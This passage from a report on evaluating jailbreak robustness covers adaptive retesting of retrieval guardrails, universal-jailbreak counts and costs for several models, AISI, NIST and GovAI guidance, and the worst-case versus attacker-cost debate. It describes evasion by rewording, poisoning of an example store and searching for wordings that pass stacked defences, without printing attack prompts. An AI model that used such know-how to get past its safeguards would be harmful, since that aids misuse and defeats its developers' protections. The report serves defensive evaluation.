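Adaptive tests need more work after the store changes because the attacker can search for the changed area. A new "allow" example may leave the neighbours of every old test request unchanged but let a differently worded request through. If the store updates every day, tests of a saved copy soon go out of date, so the developer has to rely on the tests of a changing store described earlier.

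A newer protected model isn't necessarily safer. Expert-chosen combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, while Timm and colleagues found none in Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in the other four fields, so a developer who retested only biology would have seen only the improvement.

A new attack method or a better attacking model can make a robustness claim untenable, even if the measurement behind it is still correct. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol among their 1,500 fixed combinations. The AI Frontiers opinion article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* later reported that a universal jailbreak had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. A result should therefore carry a review date even if nobody changes the guardrail.

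### What does official guidance require?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the closest official match to this approach. In AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers the claim covers.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
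5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

AISI divides safeguards into those that stop harmful use of a system, those that keep attackers from gaining access, and those that maintain the protection over time. A guardrail belongs in the first group, account bans in the second, and the process that updates an example store in the third. AISI also wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence, and it cites new jailbreaks as a reason to reassess.

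These steps fit the ladder well, but they leave developers to decide how much evidence is enough. AISI lists tests on existing datasets as acceptable evidence, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks, but on the ladder those tests could support only the first claim. The institute published the principles before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and it expects to update them. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template. Both are recommendations, not legal requirements.

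*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this scheme, rewording a request to get past a guardrail is evasion, and tampering with the store resembles data poisoning. A developer can use these categories to write a threat model, but they don't provide a pass mark. The common vocabulary is meant to inform later standards and practice guides.

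NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but in November 2026 its website still listed the March 2025 edition as final, with a note about an error to be fixed in a future revision. According to Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), NIST warned that methods for reducing these attacks were still developing.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends publishing how easily attackers can bypass safeguards and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. It also recommends reporting separate results for each major way of deploying a model, which would matter for a guardrail whose retrieval store or threshold differs between customers. GovAI notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

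### Worst-case security or a higher cost for attackers?

Researchers also disagree about what a guardrail has to withstand. Nasr and colleagues take the traditional view in computer security that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack beats it, however much computing power the attack needs. They exempt defences that, like good ciphers, would take more computation to break than current technology can provide, but no guardrail described here comes close to that.

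Others argue that a guardrail can be useful even if a determined attacker could beat it, because many people who would send a harmful request won't spend weeks trying to get it answered. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* takes this approach in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a model of attackers' behaviour is then used to estimate how much misuse that effort would prevent.

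A strict pass-or-fail standard would miss large differences in how much it costs to break a guardrail, as FAR.AI's results show. With random combinations, finding one universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if one exists in the space they searched. GPT-5.6 Sol was later broken, but it would be unreasonable to treat it as no better protected than Grok 4.5.

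But these costs are easy to overinterpret. They assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations at random, while the expert's choices worked far more often. They also depend on how much initial screening the attacker does when testing each combination. Varying this changed the typical cost for Gemini from $285 to $3,300, although the order of the models stayed the same. A developer also has to subtract what the attack would cost without the guardrail, and for Blacklight, an image defence, the difference was very small.

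Sharing jailbreaks is a bigger problem for the cost argument. If one person spends $14,200 on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14.20 per person. Adding more defences doesn't necessarily solve this. Two guardrails that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through 1% if their errors were independent, but an attacker who searches for wordings that pass both may do much better. Developers have to test the defences together before claiming a combined benefit.

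The standard should depend on how much harm one successful attack can do. A guardrail that keeps insults out of a music app is worthwhile if it makes abuse tedious. If a single answer could help someone make a biological weapon, making attacks harder isn't enough, and the developer needs worst-case evidence or other ways to limit what the model can do. Between these extremes, the value of making attacks harder depends on how long an attack keeps working after it is shared. A retrieval guardrail may have an advantage because its developer can quickly add the attack to the store.
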